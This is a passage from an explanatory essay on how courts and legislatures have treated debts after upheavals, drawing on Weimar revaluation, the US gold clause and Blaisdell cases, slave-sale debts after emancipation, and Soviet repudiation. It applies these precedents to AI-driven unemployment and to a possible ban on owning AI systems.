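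The company's bigger problem is the risk it took on. It committed to a fixed volume for ten years when machine translation was already in wide use, and it could have asked for a right to cancel. Quinn Emanuel cites a Michigan case about the solar-panel maker Kyocera, which had a long-term contract to buy raw material when panel prices collapsed. The court refused to excuse Kyocera under the contract's force majeure clause, and noted that it could have negotiated a clause to cover unprofitability. An English or American court would probably hold the machinery company to its contract too. A German court could in principle reduce the volume, but German law usually leaves a buyer with the risk of having no use for what it bought.

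The result might change if the company had bought the translations only because a regulator required human translators, the agency knew this, and the regulator then dropped the requirement. The company would then be much closer to Henry's position, because the translations' only purpose would have disappeared.

### An upheaval that everyone has predicted

The date of the contract also matters, because courts look at what people could have foreseen when they signed. In New York, a party claiming impracticability generally has to show that the event was not foreseeable at that time, according to Mayer Brown (2026), also a law firm. The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving of foreseeable risks. Transatlantic knew that the canal might become dangerous, but the judges observed that people who see a risk don't always settle who will bear it, "often simply because they are too busy". They still held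 the company to a stricter standard because it had seemed willing to take abnormal risks.

Each prominent forecast of AI disruption therefore makes a later claim of surprise less believable. A lawyer for the translation agency could show the judge surveys of AI researchers and predictions by the heads of AI laboratories, all from before the contract. Investment would also be evidence of what people expected. In the spent-fuel case, the Fourth Circuit reasoned that Exxon, Gulf Oil and General Electric wouldn't have planned to enter reprocessing if its collapse had been foreseeable. The same reasoning would now count against anyone who claims that AI came as a shock. Quinn Emanuel cites a projection that AI data centres will need $5.2 trillion of investment by the end of the decade, and investors would be unlikely to commit that much if they expected AI to change little.

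The machinery company could reply that it foresaw progress in AI but not this particular event. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument when it noted that Egypt's seizure of the canal company didn't necessarily mean that anyone would block the canal. Or the company could argue, as ALCOA did, that it foresaw the kind of change but not its size. Both replies would be more convincing after an abrupt transformation than after ten years of steadily better software. The doctrine is therefore least useful for gradual change, which is the kind courts are best able to handle.

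The older a contract is, the easier it is to argue that the parties did not foresee advanced AI. A judge might believe that two companies signing a thirty-year supply agreement in 2005 gave no thought to AI, but that agreement ends in 2035, and fewer such contracts remain each year. For new contracts, the law firm Quinn Emanuel advises data-centre companies to specify whether an event must be unforeseeable to excuse performance and, if so, as of what date.

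### Why losing a profession doesn't cancel a loan

One of the agency's translators borrowed $60,000 in 2026, at 7% over ten years, and pays $697 a month. By 2029 she has lost all her clients to AI and still owes about $46,000. If she asked a court to excuse her from the loan, she would almost certainly lose, even though she did nothing wrong and may not have seen the change coming.

She would have difficulty getting the loan excused because the payment is still $697, and only her ability to pay it has changed. American courts excuse a debtor when nobody could do what the contract requires, but not when only that debtor can't. Under the Restatement's comments, neither a shift in the market nor a lack of money usually releases anyone. The purpose of the loan hasn't failed either, since she wanted $60,000 in 2026 and got it. With a fixed repayment, she bears the risk that her income will fall.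 The lender bears the risk that she will default, and charges interest partly for that.

Courts don't excuse businesses for running short of money either. Quinn Emanuel cites a January 2025 case in which a New York federal court held a company to its contract after a dispute with lenders interrupted its cash flow, even though the contract's force majeure clause extended to other causes beyond the company's control. German lawyers have a maxim for this principle, *Geld hat man zu haben*, roughly "one is expected to have money". France's highest civil court ruled in 2014 that a debtor can't escape an obligation to pay money by pleading force majeure.

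Winning might not help her much either. When a court treats a contract as void, each side generally has to give back the value it received, so she could stop owing interest but still owe what remained of the $60,000, perhaps all at once.

Her best argument is the economic view, which O'Keefe attributes to Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield, that courts should put such losses on whoever could more cheaply prevent or insure against them. A bank with thousands of borrowers can absorb one bad loan far more easily than she can absorb the loss of her career. But AI would hit many of those borrowers in the same year, and a bank can't spread losses that come all at once. In any case, courts don't reopen ordinary loans on this ground.

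Bankruptcy is a more realistic way out because it is designed for people who can't pay and doesn't depend on whether anyone foresaw AI. But it handles debtors one at a time, so if millions of people couldn't pay, a legislature would be more likely to help them than a judge.

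## When governments rewrite private debts: Germany in the 1920s and the United States in the 1930s

Governments have changed the terms of private debts for whole classes of debtors and creditors before. After Germany's hyperinflation of 1923, judges and then lawmakers restored part of the value of old debts, which helped lenders. In the United States during the Great Depression, Congress cancelled a clause that protected lenders in most of the country's long-term debts, and Minnesota let people who had defaulted on their mortgages stay in their homes for longer. Both measures helped borrowers. Registries, courts and sheriffs kept working in both countries, but the government was no longer willing to leave the terms alone.

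### A mortgage worth a millionth of a pfennig

Before the First World War, a US dollar cost about 4.20 German marks. Germany paid for the war largely by borrowing, and after the war the central bank issued more and more paper money. A dollar cost 7,400 marks in December 1922 and more than 4.2 trillion in November 1923. On 15 November 1923 the authorities issued a new currency, the Rentenmark, worth a trillion of the old paper marks.

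The law treated one mark as equal to any other. Suppose a widow in Berlin had lent 10,000 marks against a house in 1913, when that was worth about $2,380. If the owner repaid her at face value in mid-November 1923, she received marks worth a hundred-millionth of a Rentenmark, and the owner kept the house free of debt. The government benefited from the same rule, because the 156 billion marks it had owed by 1918 were now worth less than 0.16 Rentenmarks.

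Some judges had already stopped accepting this. In May 1923 a court in Darmstadt ruled that a lender who had lent gold marks on a mortgage didn't have to take repayment in paper marks. A cable in the Otago Daily Times, *German Finance* (1923), described the decision as striking at the basis of the whole currency system.

The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court, took up the question in a case about a mortgage of 13,000 marks on land in Lüderitzbucht, in what is now Namibia. The debt fell due in April 1920. The owner transferred 18,980 marks to cover the loan and overdue interest, and asked the lender to have the mortgage removed from the land register. The lender refused, calling it "pure mockery" that landowners could pay off their creditors in almost worthless paper. Two lower courts sided with the owner. The Reichsgericht reversed them on 28 November 1923 (*RGZ 107, 78*).

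German currency law made banknotes legal tender at face value, but paragraph 242 of the Civil Code required debtors to meet their obligations in good faith. The judges gave priority to good faith because the lawmakers who had made the notes legal tender hadn't imagined that the notes could lose nearly all their value. They also reasoned that a borrower owes the lender the same value, not just the same number of marks. A borrower who owned land had usually been compensated already, since the land's price in paper marks had soared.

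The Reichsgericht set no percentage. Lower courts were to look mainly at how far the price of the land had risen, but also at the debtor's economic strength, the taxes on the land, and any loss of rent caused by laws protecting tenants. It made no difference whether lawyers in 1920 would have thought such a claim possible, so an owner who had followed the law as it was then understood could still owe money in 1923.

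The ruling came thirteen days after the new currency, too late to help anyone during the inflation, and each lender still had to argue over a separate sum. In February 1924 the government tried to settle the matter with an emergency decree that gave lenders 15% of the original value of outstanding mortgages and nothing more on those already repaid. Lawyers disputed whether the decree was valid. In July 1925 the German parliament replaced it with a Revaluation Act, which raised the general rate for mortgages to 25% and reopened some that borrowers had paid off.

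| Rule in force | What the Berlin lender could claim on 10,000 marks lent in 1913 |
|---|---|
| Face value, mid-November 1923 | 10,000 paper marks, worth a millionth of a pfennig |
| Reichsgericht ruling, 28 November 1923 | More than face value, but a judge would decide how much |
| Emergency decree, February 1924 | 1,500 gold marks (about $357) |
| Revaluation Act, July 1925 | 2,500 gold marks (about $595) |

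The Act applied retroactively to repayments made from 15 June 1922. If the owner had repaid the 10,000 marks in December 1922, when they were worth about $1.35, or 5.7 gold marks, the Act credited that amount and left roughly 2,494 gold marks still to pay. If the owner had repaid at the start of June 1922, the marks were worth only around $31, but the Act counted them at face value, so the debt was settled. Repaying two weeks before the cutoff rather than on it could therefore save an owner nearly a quarter of the original loan.

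The widow's sound investment became almost worthless, and then she got a quarter of it back. The owner's debt almost disappeared, but then the owner owed a quarter of it again and might already have spent the money.

### The clause that was supposed to prevent this

American lenders had protected themselves against this kind of loss. During the Civil War the United States had issued paper money that traded for less than gold, and afterwards lenders routinely included a *gold clause* in their contracts. It entitled them to gold coin of the weight set by law when the contract was signed, or to the value of that coin in other money. A committee of the House of Representatives found that virtually all American debts had a gold clause by 1933. Chicago Booth's *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?* puts the long-term bonds with gold clauses at roughly $100 billion, in an economy that produced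 about $60 billion a year.

President Roosevelt wanted to revive the economy by reducing the dollar's value in gold. Gold clauses would then have increased the number of dollars that nearly every borrower owed. On 5 June 1933 Congress therefore passed a joint resolution declaring the clauses contrary to public policy, in old and new contracts alike. Debtors could pay "dollar for dollar" in ordinary money. In January 1934 the government raised the official price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35, an increase of 69%.

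The day after that change, interest fell due on a $1,000 bond that the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad had issued in 1930. The bond paid 4.5% a year and would mature in 1960. The railroad offered the holder, Norman, the $22.50 printed on the coupon. He demanded $38.10 and sued.

| | With the gold clause | Under the 1933 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Interest every six months | $38.10 | $22.50 |
| Repayment of the $1,000 in 1960, with gold at $35 | $1,693.13 | $1,000 |
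| Gold which that repayment would buy | 48.4 ounces | 28.6 ounces |

In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Norman by five votes to four, holding that private parties can't put their dealings beyond Congress's power over money by contract. Chief Justice Hughes also pointed to the practical effect on railroads and cities, which collected fares and taxes in the new dollars. If they had to pay $1.69 for every dollar of debt, their income and debts would be on different monetary standards.

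Norman's lawyer had a good reply to the first point. He said that Congress also has power over weights and measures, but nobody would think it could let a seller who owes a bushel of wheat deliver half a bushel. He also complained that Congress had abolished the clauses only because there were so many of them. The House committee had more or less admitted this when it wrote that gold clauses in a few contracts would be "a matter of no particular consequence".

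This is awkward for anyone who now wants a contract to survive an upheaval caused by AI, because a protective clause is most likely to hold while it is rare. Once nearly every lender has one, the clauses can obstruct economic policy, which gives the legislature a reason to remove them. Specifying a different measure of value may not help either. Some railroad bonds let holders choose payment in Dutch guilders, and in 1939 the Supreme Court held that the resolution blocked this too.

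### A right without any money

The federal government's own bonds also had gold clauses. The Supreme Court decided *Perry v. United States* on the same day as Norman's case. Perry held a $10,000 war bond from 1918 and asked for $16,931.25. Hughes agreed with him that Congress had violated the Constitution. He wrote that Congress may override private contracts that obstruct its policy, but it can't borrow on the credit of the United States and then change what it owes.

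Perry still got nothing beyond the $10,000. A creditor who sues for breach of contract has to show a loss, and by 1934 an American could neither export gold freely nor sell it on an open market at home. Gold coins would have been worth no more to Perry than the same number of ordinary dollars, and he hadn't tried to show that those dollars bought less than before. The Court said that paying him more would be "an unjustified enrichment".

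This reasoning is partly circular, because the government that broke the promise had also passed the restrictions that made the breach harmless. Justice Stone, who agreed with the majority on the result, saw little use in assuring Perry of an inviolable right while denying him any remedy. McReynolds, writing for the four dissenters, called the outcome "confiscation of property rights and repudiation of national obligations". But Hughes was right about purchasing power. American prices were lower in 1934 than in 1918, so $10,000 bought more than it had when the government sold the bond. Perry missed out on a large gain in dollars, while the widow in Berlin lost most of her savings.

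### Lenders who gained from being paid less

The economist Randall Kroszner found that corporate bond prices rose by an average of 0.89% on the day of the rulings, even though the court had cancelled bondholders' claim to an extra 69%. Bonds of the weaker companies rose most. Shares in companies with debts gained 5%, against 3.5% for companies without any.

Kroszner's explanation, as Chicago Booth summarises it, is that many companies could not have paid the larger sum, and their bondholders would have faced years of bankruptcy proceedings. Heavy debts also discourage a company from investing, since the profits go to its lenders, and may tempt its owners to gamble on very risky projects. For a bondholder, a dependable dollar could be worth more than a claim to $1.69 against a failing company. Federal bonds with gold clauses fell in price, which fits this account because nobody doubted that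 the government could pay the extra. Holders of those bonds lost the extra money without avoiding a bankruptcy.

The evidence is suggestive, though it covers a very short period. Companies without debts also gained 3.5%, so much of the rally must have been general relief. Only the further 1.5 percentage points can be attributed to having debts, and riskier companies' shares may move more on good news anyway. Time magazine reported soon afterwards that share prices had fallen back and trading was slow again. The pattern across strong and weak companies is more convincing than the size of the gains.

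The wait for a ruling also hurt investment. For twenty months after the resolution, companies didn't know whether they would owe $1.00 or $1.69 on each dollar of gold-clause debt. In research described on VoxEU, Gomes, Kilic and Plante compared industrial companies with more and less of this debt. Those with more cut investment in 1933 and 1934 and paid out more to shareholders, then reversed course once the Supreme Court ruled. The researchers attribute about a third of the fall in public companies' investment in those two years to this episode.

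*The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that investors were still willing to buy new Treasury debt after the government broke its promise, and that the Treasury's borrowing costs rose only slightly. A government's concern for its reputation may therefore not be enough to protect creditors.

### Two more years in a Minneapolis house

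American states have less freedom than Congress to change debts. The Constitution's Contract Clause forbids them to pass any "law impairing the obligation of contracts". Its framers had seen states suspend debt collection and issue paper money to relieve debtors after the War of Independence, until lenders lost confidence.

By 1933 Minnesota had good reason to try again. More than half its people lived on farms, and corn had sold for as little as eight cents a bushel. Iron mines were producing less than 15% of their normal output. In one county, 78% of taxes were overdue. The legislature passed a *moratorium*, a law that suspends debt collection for a time without cancelling the debts. In the law, as the Supreme Court later summarised it, the legislature cited unemployment, very low prices and an almost complete lack of credit, and warned that property was being sold in foreclosure for much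 less than its true value.

A married couple named Blaisdell had borrowed $3,800 against a fourteen-room house in Minneapolis. They lived in three of the rooms and offered the rest for rent. After they defaulted, their lender forced a sale of the house in May 1932 and bought it for the $3,700.98 they owed. They had a year to buy the house back, or *redeem* it, by paying that sum plus the lender's costs, but nobody would lend them the money. Two weeks before the year was up, the new law came into force, and a court extended their deadline to 1 May 1935.

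In return they had to pay the lender $40 a month, which the court judged to be a fair rent. The lender put this towards taxes, insurance, interest and the debt. Interest kept running. Over two years the Blaisdells would pay $960 and gain time and a place to live, but the debt would be no smaller, and they would still need $4,258.82 to redeem the house.

The lender argued that the law violated the Contract Clause, but lost by five votes to four in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). Chief Justice Hughes accepted that an emergency gives a state no new powers. But he reasoned that every contract is subject to the state's continuing power to protect its people's vital interests, and that an emergency can justify using that power. He gave five reasons why Minnesota had used it properly: the emergency was real, the law protected society and not just a favoured few, the relief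 suited the emergency, its conditions were reasonable, and it was temporary. He also noted that most of the lenders were companies that wanted their money back, not houses to live in. However, he said that a state could not adopt "the repudiation of debts" as its policy, and that the law could not outlast the emergency.

Justice Sutherland replied that the framers had written the clause to stop precisely this kind of law in this kind of crisis. He had strong evidence. Luther Martin, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, had opposed the clause because it would prevent states from helping debtors in times of "great public calamity". The Court had also struck down similar extensions after the panics of 1837 and 1893. Sutherland expected one exception to lead to others, and thought a constitution was worthless unless courts upheld it even when doing so caused hardship.

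He also dismissed the $40 a month. Without the moratorium, the lender would have owned the house from May 1933 and could have rented it out or sold it, so he argued that the state was paying the lender with part of the lender's own property. He was right, but he left out how much the lender stood to gain from foreclosure. The trial court valued the house at $6,000, and the lender had put $4,056.39 into it, not counting interest since the sale. The delay therefore mostly postponed a profit of up to about $1,900. A lender who was owed more than the house was worth would have had a stronger complaint.

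Sutherland had the better argument about the history. Hughes answered that judges had long ago stopped reading the clause literally, and that borrowers and lenders might have both been ruined if the state had been unable to act in 1933. Four justices dissented, so the Blaisdells would have lost their house if one more had joined them. The same four dissented in both gold cases.

### If AI put millions out of work

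This kind of help came late and was only partial. The Blaisdells' lender had foreclosed almost a year before Minnesota acted, and German lenders waited until 1925 for a general rate of 25%. The rules could also change after people had relied on them. German owners who had paid off their mortgages became debtors again. Congress made gold clauses legal again in 1977, too late for Norman, whose bond had matured seventeen years earlier.

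These governments acted because many people were in trouble at once. Minnesota would not have passed a law to help one bankrupt farmer, however blameless, just as a court rarely excuses one borrower for losing a job. Mass unemployment caused by AI would recreate several features of 1933. Many borrowers would default in the same months through no fault of their own, lenders would be reluctant to refinance them, and forced sales could push house prices down for everyone. Lenders might even favour a general delay in foreclosures, because otherwise they would all be selling houses at once.

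The largest difference is how long the trouble would last. A moratorium is meant for borrowers who will recover. Miners could go back to work once steelmakers wanted iron again, but a translator whose occupation has disappeared may never earn as much as before. Suppose the 41-year-old borrower who pays $2,000 a month loses her job to AI, her state copies Minnesota's law, and her house would rent for $1,400 a month. She could stay for two years by paying $1,400 a month, if she could afford even that. At the end she would be $14,400 behind, plus interest, with no better prospect of catching up.

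She would need a smaller debt or a new source of income. Minnesota's law is a poor precedent for cutting debts, since Hughes approved it partly because it left the whole debt standing. Congress has more power to cut them, since the Contract Clause doesn't bind it and the Constitution lets it pass bankruptcy laws. Devaluation would help her less than it helped the railroads, which collected fares in the devalued dollars, because she would have no wages.

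The other big difference is that the country might be getting richer. In 1933 farms, mines and factories were all earning less, and relief for one group largely meant a loss for another that was also struggling. If AI raised output while wages fell, a government could tax the gains and give people money to meet their payments, without changing any contracts. It is less certain that a government would do this. More than half of Minnesotans lived on farms when their legislature acted, but AI might ruin one occupation at a time, so that no group of debtors is ever large enough to get a law passed.

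## When a kind of property is abolished: debts after the end of American slavery

After Germany and Minnesota changed their rules on mortgages, people could still own the mortgaged houses. American slaveholders had bought people on credit and borrowed money against them. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country in 1865 but didn't mention these debts.

Many debtors then refused to pay for people whom nobody could own any more, and their creditors sued. Perrone (2023) finds in *The Contract Controversy* that at least 41% of the lawsuits about slavery that followed emancipation involved a contract for the sale or hire of enslaved people.

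### The price of a man named Albert

In Arkansas in March 1861, a slaveholder named Osborn sold a man named Albert, aged about 23, for $1,300. The buyers gave Osborn a promissory note, a written promise to pay, due on 26 December with interest at 10% a year. The bill of sale guaranteed that Albert was healthy, that he was "a slave for life", and that Osborn's title to him was "clear and perfect".

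Osborn sued on the note in February 1869, by which time simple interest had added about $1,020. The buyers answered that they owed nothing because the government had freed Albert on 1 January 1862. By the dates they gave, the note had fallen due six days before that. Henry Caldwell, a federal judge in Arkansas, agreed that they owed nothing. He held that the Thirteenth Amendment had repealed the law that let sellers collect such debts, and he saw no reason to help a slave dealer recover "the fruits of his barbarous traffic".

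The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Osborn v. Nicholson* (1871). Justice Swayne, writing for the majority, started from the premise that the sale was lawful when it was made. Osborn had truthfully promised that Albert was a slave for life under the law of 1861, but he hadn't promised that the law would stay the same. Swayne compared abolition to eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. Someone who sells land with a guarantee of good title doesn't have to refund the price if the state later takes the land for a railroad. The buyers could have asked for a guarantee against emancipation, and the Court wouldn't add one for them.

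Swayne also relied on an English case from British Guiana. A buyer had agreed to pay £7,800 in six instalments for the labour of 153 former slaves whom the law still bound to work as "apprentices". After he had paid four instalments, the colony's government set the apprentices free. The English judges made him pay the other two, because the right to the labour was already his when the government ended it.

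Lastly, Swayne held that Osborn's right to the money had "vested", meaning it already belonged to him when the amendment came into force. Courts shouldn't read a law as destroying such rights unless its wording is clear, and nothing in the amendment mentioned them. Arkansas had tried to cancel these debts in its 1868 constitution, but Swayne ruled that this violated the Contract Clause, which the Blaisdells' lender invoked in 1934.

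The comparison with the railroad has a weakness, because a government that takes land has to pay for it, and a buyer who still owes the price can use the compensation to pay it. Albert's buyers had no right to compensation from the government.

Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who had opposed slavery long before the war, dissented. He argued that contracts to buy and sell people were against natural justice, so only the statutes and customs of the slave states had ever supported them. The Thirteenth Amendment had removed that support, he said, and courts could refuse to enforce the contracts. In his view, the original Constitution's Contract Clause couldn't invalidate state laws that carried out the new amendments.

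Chase also pointed out that the country had refused to compensate slaveholders, which he thought was defensible only if claims based on slavery deserved no protection. This is his best argument, since Osborn would have received nothing if he had kept Albert, but could still collect the full price with interest because he had sold him on credit. An Arkansas judge, John McClure, had similarly written that he didn't see why a note given for a slave was "any more sacred" than the ownership of the slave.

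The majority's decision fits ordinary contract law well. Like the translator who borrowed $60,000 and then lost her clients, Albert's buyers had received what they bargained for, and only the payment remained. Cancelling the note would also have moved the loss from one slaveholder to another. The main disagreement was over whether the amendment ended only the ownership of people or also the legal obligations that arose from it. The amendment's wording didn't settle this, and in many state courts a single vote decided it.

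### Different answers in Louisiana

Six Southern states had banned the enforcement of slave contracts: Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana and South Carolina in their new constitutions, and Alabama by ordinance. Robert Elliott, a Black delegate in South Carolina, said the buyer had already received a sentence, "the loss of the slave", and proposed that the seller now lose the money. State courts struck down most of these bans, and the Supreme Court rejected Georgia's.

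Louisiana's courts had refused to enforce contracts for the sale of slaves in 1867, before the state adopted its ban. The Supreme Court held that it had no power to review those decisions, but in *Boyce v. Tabb* (1873) it allowed a creditor to collect on such a note from Louisiana in federal court. A creditor from another state could therefore win there, while a Louisiana creditor with an identical note would lose in state court.

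### A loan secured on people and land

Perrone's *Wreck and Ruin* (2023) describes what happened to a secured loan when most of the collateral disappeared. In 1854 Andrew Calhoun bought Fort Hill, a plantation in South Carolina, from his mother Floride, the widow of the proslavery politician John C. Calhoun. He borrowed the full price of $49,000 from his mother and sister. Of this, $15,000 was for the land, $5,000 for tools and other equipment, and $29,000 for fifty enslaved people. He signed two mortgages, one on the land and one on the people, and each secured the whole debt.

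He had paid only $9,000 when he died in March 1865. Emancipation then eliminated 59% of the value of what he had bought, at the original prices. His widow, Margaret, argued that the mortgage had made the lenders the owners of the fifty people, so the lenders should bear the loss. South Carolina's highest court disagreed in 1870, reasoning that a mortgage is only security for a debt and that the debt survives without it. The lenders could still take the land, and Fort Hill went to auction in January 1872. The U.S. Supreme Court likewise applied its *Osborn* ruling to a $10,000 note secured by a mortgage.

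Judges often said that slaveholders had known the risk. The court in the Calhoun case supposed that buyers had allowed for the chance of emancipation and paid less. This is plausible for a sale in March 1861, when several states had already seceded, but much less so for one in 1854. Perrone considers the risk "all but unfathomable before the war". Alabama's highest court accepted that nobody could have anticipated emancipation, but still made debtors pay. An explicit clause did help. Some wartime contracts to hire enslaved workers included terms for what would happen if the labour was lost, and courts enforced them.

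Debtors had little success with other kinds of relief. Several states passed homestead exemptions, which protect some of a debtor's property from creditors, and applied them to existing debts. The Supreme Court eventually struck down the retroactive ones under the Contract Clause. But Congress had recognised some state exemptions in its Bankruptcy Act of 1867.

### Compensation for owners

Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, cancelled two other sets of claims. It barred the United States and every state from paying debts incurred to support the rebellion, which left people who had lent to the Confederacy with nothing, while protecting the Union's own public debt. It also voided "any claim for the loss or emancipation of any slave". Judge Caldwell thought this clause also cancelled private debts like the one Albert's buyers owed, but its main purpose was to stop governments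 from compensating slaveholders. Congress had compensated slaveholders when it ended slavery in the District of Columbia, as an Oxford University Press commentary on emancipation notes, but it gave up the idea as the war went on.

Britain had compensated slaveholders in most of its colonies. Its *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* set aside £20 million for them, about 40% of the government's spending that year according to HM Treasury's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2018). The rules printed in The Gazette divided the money for each enslaved person according to the priority of any mortgages and other claims. A lender who had taken enslaved people as security therefore had a claim on the compensation instead.

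Owners also received labour. The Act required freed people aged six or over to keep working for their former owners as apprentices. Field workers owed up to 45 hours a week, and the owner could sell the right to their work. Apprentices could buy their way out early by paying the owner the appraised value of their remaining labour. The system ended in 1838.

Britain borrowed the £20 million, and the Treasury says it finished repaying the loan on 1 February 2015. Repayment took so long because the government had rolled the loan into an "undated" bond, which pays interest but has no fixed repayment date. Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020) adds that earlier investors had chances to take their money back, so nobody knows how much of the original borrowing was left by 2015. The government's statements also don't quite agree on when repayment ended. A March 2015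 announcement, *Repayment of £2.6 billion historical debt to be completed by government*, traces some of the slavery borrowing to bonds that the government planned to redeem that July.

The table uses Albert's price to show who bears the loss under three rules. It assumes the buyer still owes the full $1,300 at abolition, and it leaves out interest and the work the buyer had already forced from the enslaved person.

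| Rule | Buyer | Seller | Taxpayers | The person freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The debt stands and the state pays no compensation, as in *Osborn* | Loses $1,300 | Gets the price | Pay nothing | Receives nothing |
| The debt is void and the state pays no compensation, as in Louisiana's courts | Loses nothing | Loses $1,300 | Pay nothing | Receives nothing |
| The debt stands and the state compensates the owner in full | Loses nothing | Gets the price | Pay $1,300 | Receives nothing |

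Britain came closest to the last rule. The law can therefore treat the asset, the debt that financed it and the owner's claim to compensation differently, so a creditor who knows that the law has abolished the asset can't tell from that alone what has happened to the debt or the claim.

Enslaved people received no compensation under any of these rules (last column), although they had suffered by far the greatest wrong. Courts protected claims that the old law had recognised, such as notes, mortgages and titles. The old law had given enslaved people no right to their wages or their freedom, so they had no such claim to bring. Strict respect for existing rights can therefore preserve an old injustice under a new legal order.

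Enforcing debts from slave sales also affected people freed from slavery, although Swayne wrote that his decision didn't affect their rights or interests. In Tennessee in 1857, Henry Page, a free man, agreed to pay $3,200 for his wife Dilly and two of their children. He died in 1864, leaving nearly 300 acres, and in 1866 a court ordered the sale of the family's property to cover what he still owed the slaveholder. By then the law had freed all of them. Tennessee's highest court upheld the debt in 1871, and the family had to pay it or lose much of the land. Perrone cites research finding that the sons of slaveholding families, by contrast, had made up their families' losses by 1900, helped by marriages within the old elite, office jobs and renewed access to credit.

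### If the law ended ownership of an AI system

A legislature might one day ban ownership of certain AI systems. Suppose a company has borrowed $80 million against an AI model worth $60 million and a data centre worth $40 million. Congress then ends private ownership of the model and says nothing about loans. Under the reasoning in *Osborn* and the Calhoun case, the company would still owe the $80 million. The lender could sell the data centre for $40 million at best, and would have to pursue the company's other assets for the rest.

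An AI company's shareholders usually don't owe its debts, so if the company had no other assets, the lender would lose $40 million. The lender would lose the same amount if the loan was without recourse, meaning that it had agreed to collect only from the collateral. If Congress instead paid the company $60 million and followed the British rule on mortgages, the lender would be repaid in full and the company would keep $20 million.

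The company would have a better case for compensation than American slaveholders had after the Fourteenth Amendment. The Constitution normally requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a constitutional amendment was needed to rule out payment for slaveholders. But the company would first have to convince a court that the law had taken its property and not merely regulated a dangerous product. Congress could also try to cancel the loan itself, as it cancelled the gold clauses.

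A law might end the owner's control of a model but leave the ownership in place, for example by letting a public body decide what the model does. The lender would still legally have its security, but a buyer would pay little for a model it couldn't use. British apprenticeship, by contrast, ended the ownership of people but left their former owners with a right to their labour, which still had a price.

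The comparison with slavery fails at its most important point, because enslaved people were human beings whom the law wronged by treating them as property, while it is an open question whether any AI system has interests that matter morally. A legislature might end private ownership of AI systems for other reasons, such as safety or fear of concentrated power. Chase's argument from natural justice would then not apply, and the loan would resemble one to a factory whose product the government has banned. His argument would become relevant if lawmakers acted because they believed that ownership wronged the AI systems themselves. Some proposals go further and would let AI systems own property and make contracts.

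The two cases also differ in practice. A model without an owner would still need chips and electricity, so whoever owned the data centre might keep much of the control over the model. Models also go out of date quickly, so a lender with a five-year loan secured on one probably has more reason to worry that a better model will make it worthless than that a legislature will abolish ownership of models.

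## When a state refuses its predecessor's debts: Russia after 1917

The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in November 1917 and cancelled the tsarist government's debts within about three months. Lenders spent the rest of the century trying to get their money back, and most recovered very little. The Bolsheviks also abolished the old courts, along with much of the property those courts had protected. The United States, by contrast, kept its courts when it abolished slavery, and they usually made slave buyers pay what they still owed.

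### Who had lent to Russia

At the end of 1917 the Russian state owed about 60 billion roubles, according to figures printed with the Central Executive Committee's *Decree on Annulment of State Loans* (1918). About a quarter of this was foreign debt. Most of Russia's debt to Britain was war loans from the British government, but much of the French money had come from ordinary savers. The French government had encouraged them to buy Russian bonds because it wanted a strong ally against Germany. After the war these savers registered 1.6 million claims. *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts* (Denza and Poulsen, 2023) puts France's lending to the Russian Empire at about 4.5% of French national wealth. Britain had far fewer private claimants, but they included servants, barbers and tailors.

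### What the decrees cancelled

The decree of early February 1918 annulled all foreign loans "without exception" and most of the state's domestic bonds. Russians of small means who held up to 10,000 roubles of domestic bonds would receive bonds of a new Soviet loan in exchange. The decree protected deposits in the state savings banks, and cooperatives and town councils could claim compensation. But local commissions decided who had small means, and they could cancel savings they considered unearned, even those below 5,000 roubles.

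Other decrees stopped interest and dividend payments in December 1917 and confiscated the share capital of private banks in February 1918, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet History*. The government also abolished private ownership of land and took over many buildings in the cities. The decree reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Abolition of Private Real Estate* cancelled mortgages of 10,000 roubles or more on confiscated property and turned smaller ones into state loans. South Carolina's highest court had held that a mortgage debt survives the loss of the collateral, but Russia cancelled the larger debts when it took the property. Under such a rule, the 41-year-old American borrower could stop paying her $2,000 a month, but she would no longer own the house.

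The decree protected small savers, but inflation over the next few years made the savings accounts it had left alone worthless. In 1924, one new rouble replaced 50 billion of the old ones.

The Bolsheviks had practical as well as ideological reasons for repudiation. *The Consul General at Moscow (Simmers) to the Secretary of State* (Simmers, 1918) includes a translated article from a Bolshevik newspaper. Its writer calculated that interest on the foreign loans would cost a billion roubles a year, or about 40 roubles per family, and thought the moment for repudiation "extremely well chosen" because war and discontented workers had left the creditor countries too weak to fight for their money. Britain, France, Japan and the United States did send troops to Russia, at first mainly to keep it in the war against Germany, but they failed to remove the Bolsheviks.

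### Why the bonds kept their price

One Russian bond kept most of its price through 1919 after the state repudiated it, although one would expect repudiation to make a bond almost worthless. Oosterlinck (2004), in *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*, followed the Paris price of this fifty-year bond, which was issued in 1906 and paid 5% a year. When rumours of repudiation spread in January 1918, the price fell from 56% of face value to 50.75% within days, but it was back at 55% the day after the decree. It never fell below 45% in 1918 or 1919, and in October 1919 it reached 62.5%.

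Buyers of Russian bonds could hope for payment from several sources. The White armies fighting the Bolsheviks might win, and their leader, Admiral Kolchak, had promised to take on the debt. New states such as Poland might accept a share, following the precedent of the 1878 Treaty of Berlin, which had assigned part of the Ottoman debt to Bulgaria, Serbia and Montenegro. France might also pay, as it had reimbursed its citizens for about half of what they had invested in loans that Mexico repudiated in the 1860s. It also paid the interest due on Russian bonds in January and February 1918, and later let bondholders put some of their unpaid interest towards a French government loan.

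These hopes could justify the price even for a buyer who thought the Bolsheviks would never pay. Suppose the buyer gave the White armies a 30% chance of winning and expected the bond to be worth 90% of face value if they did. If they lost, the buyer saw an 80% chance that France would pay half of face value. Ignoring interest, the bond would be worth 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 50 = 55% of face value to this buyer.

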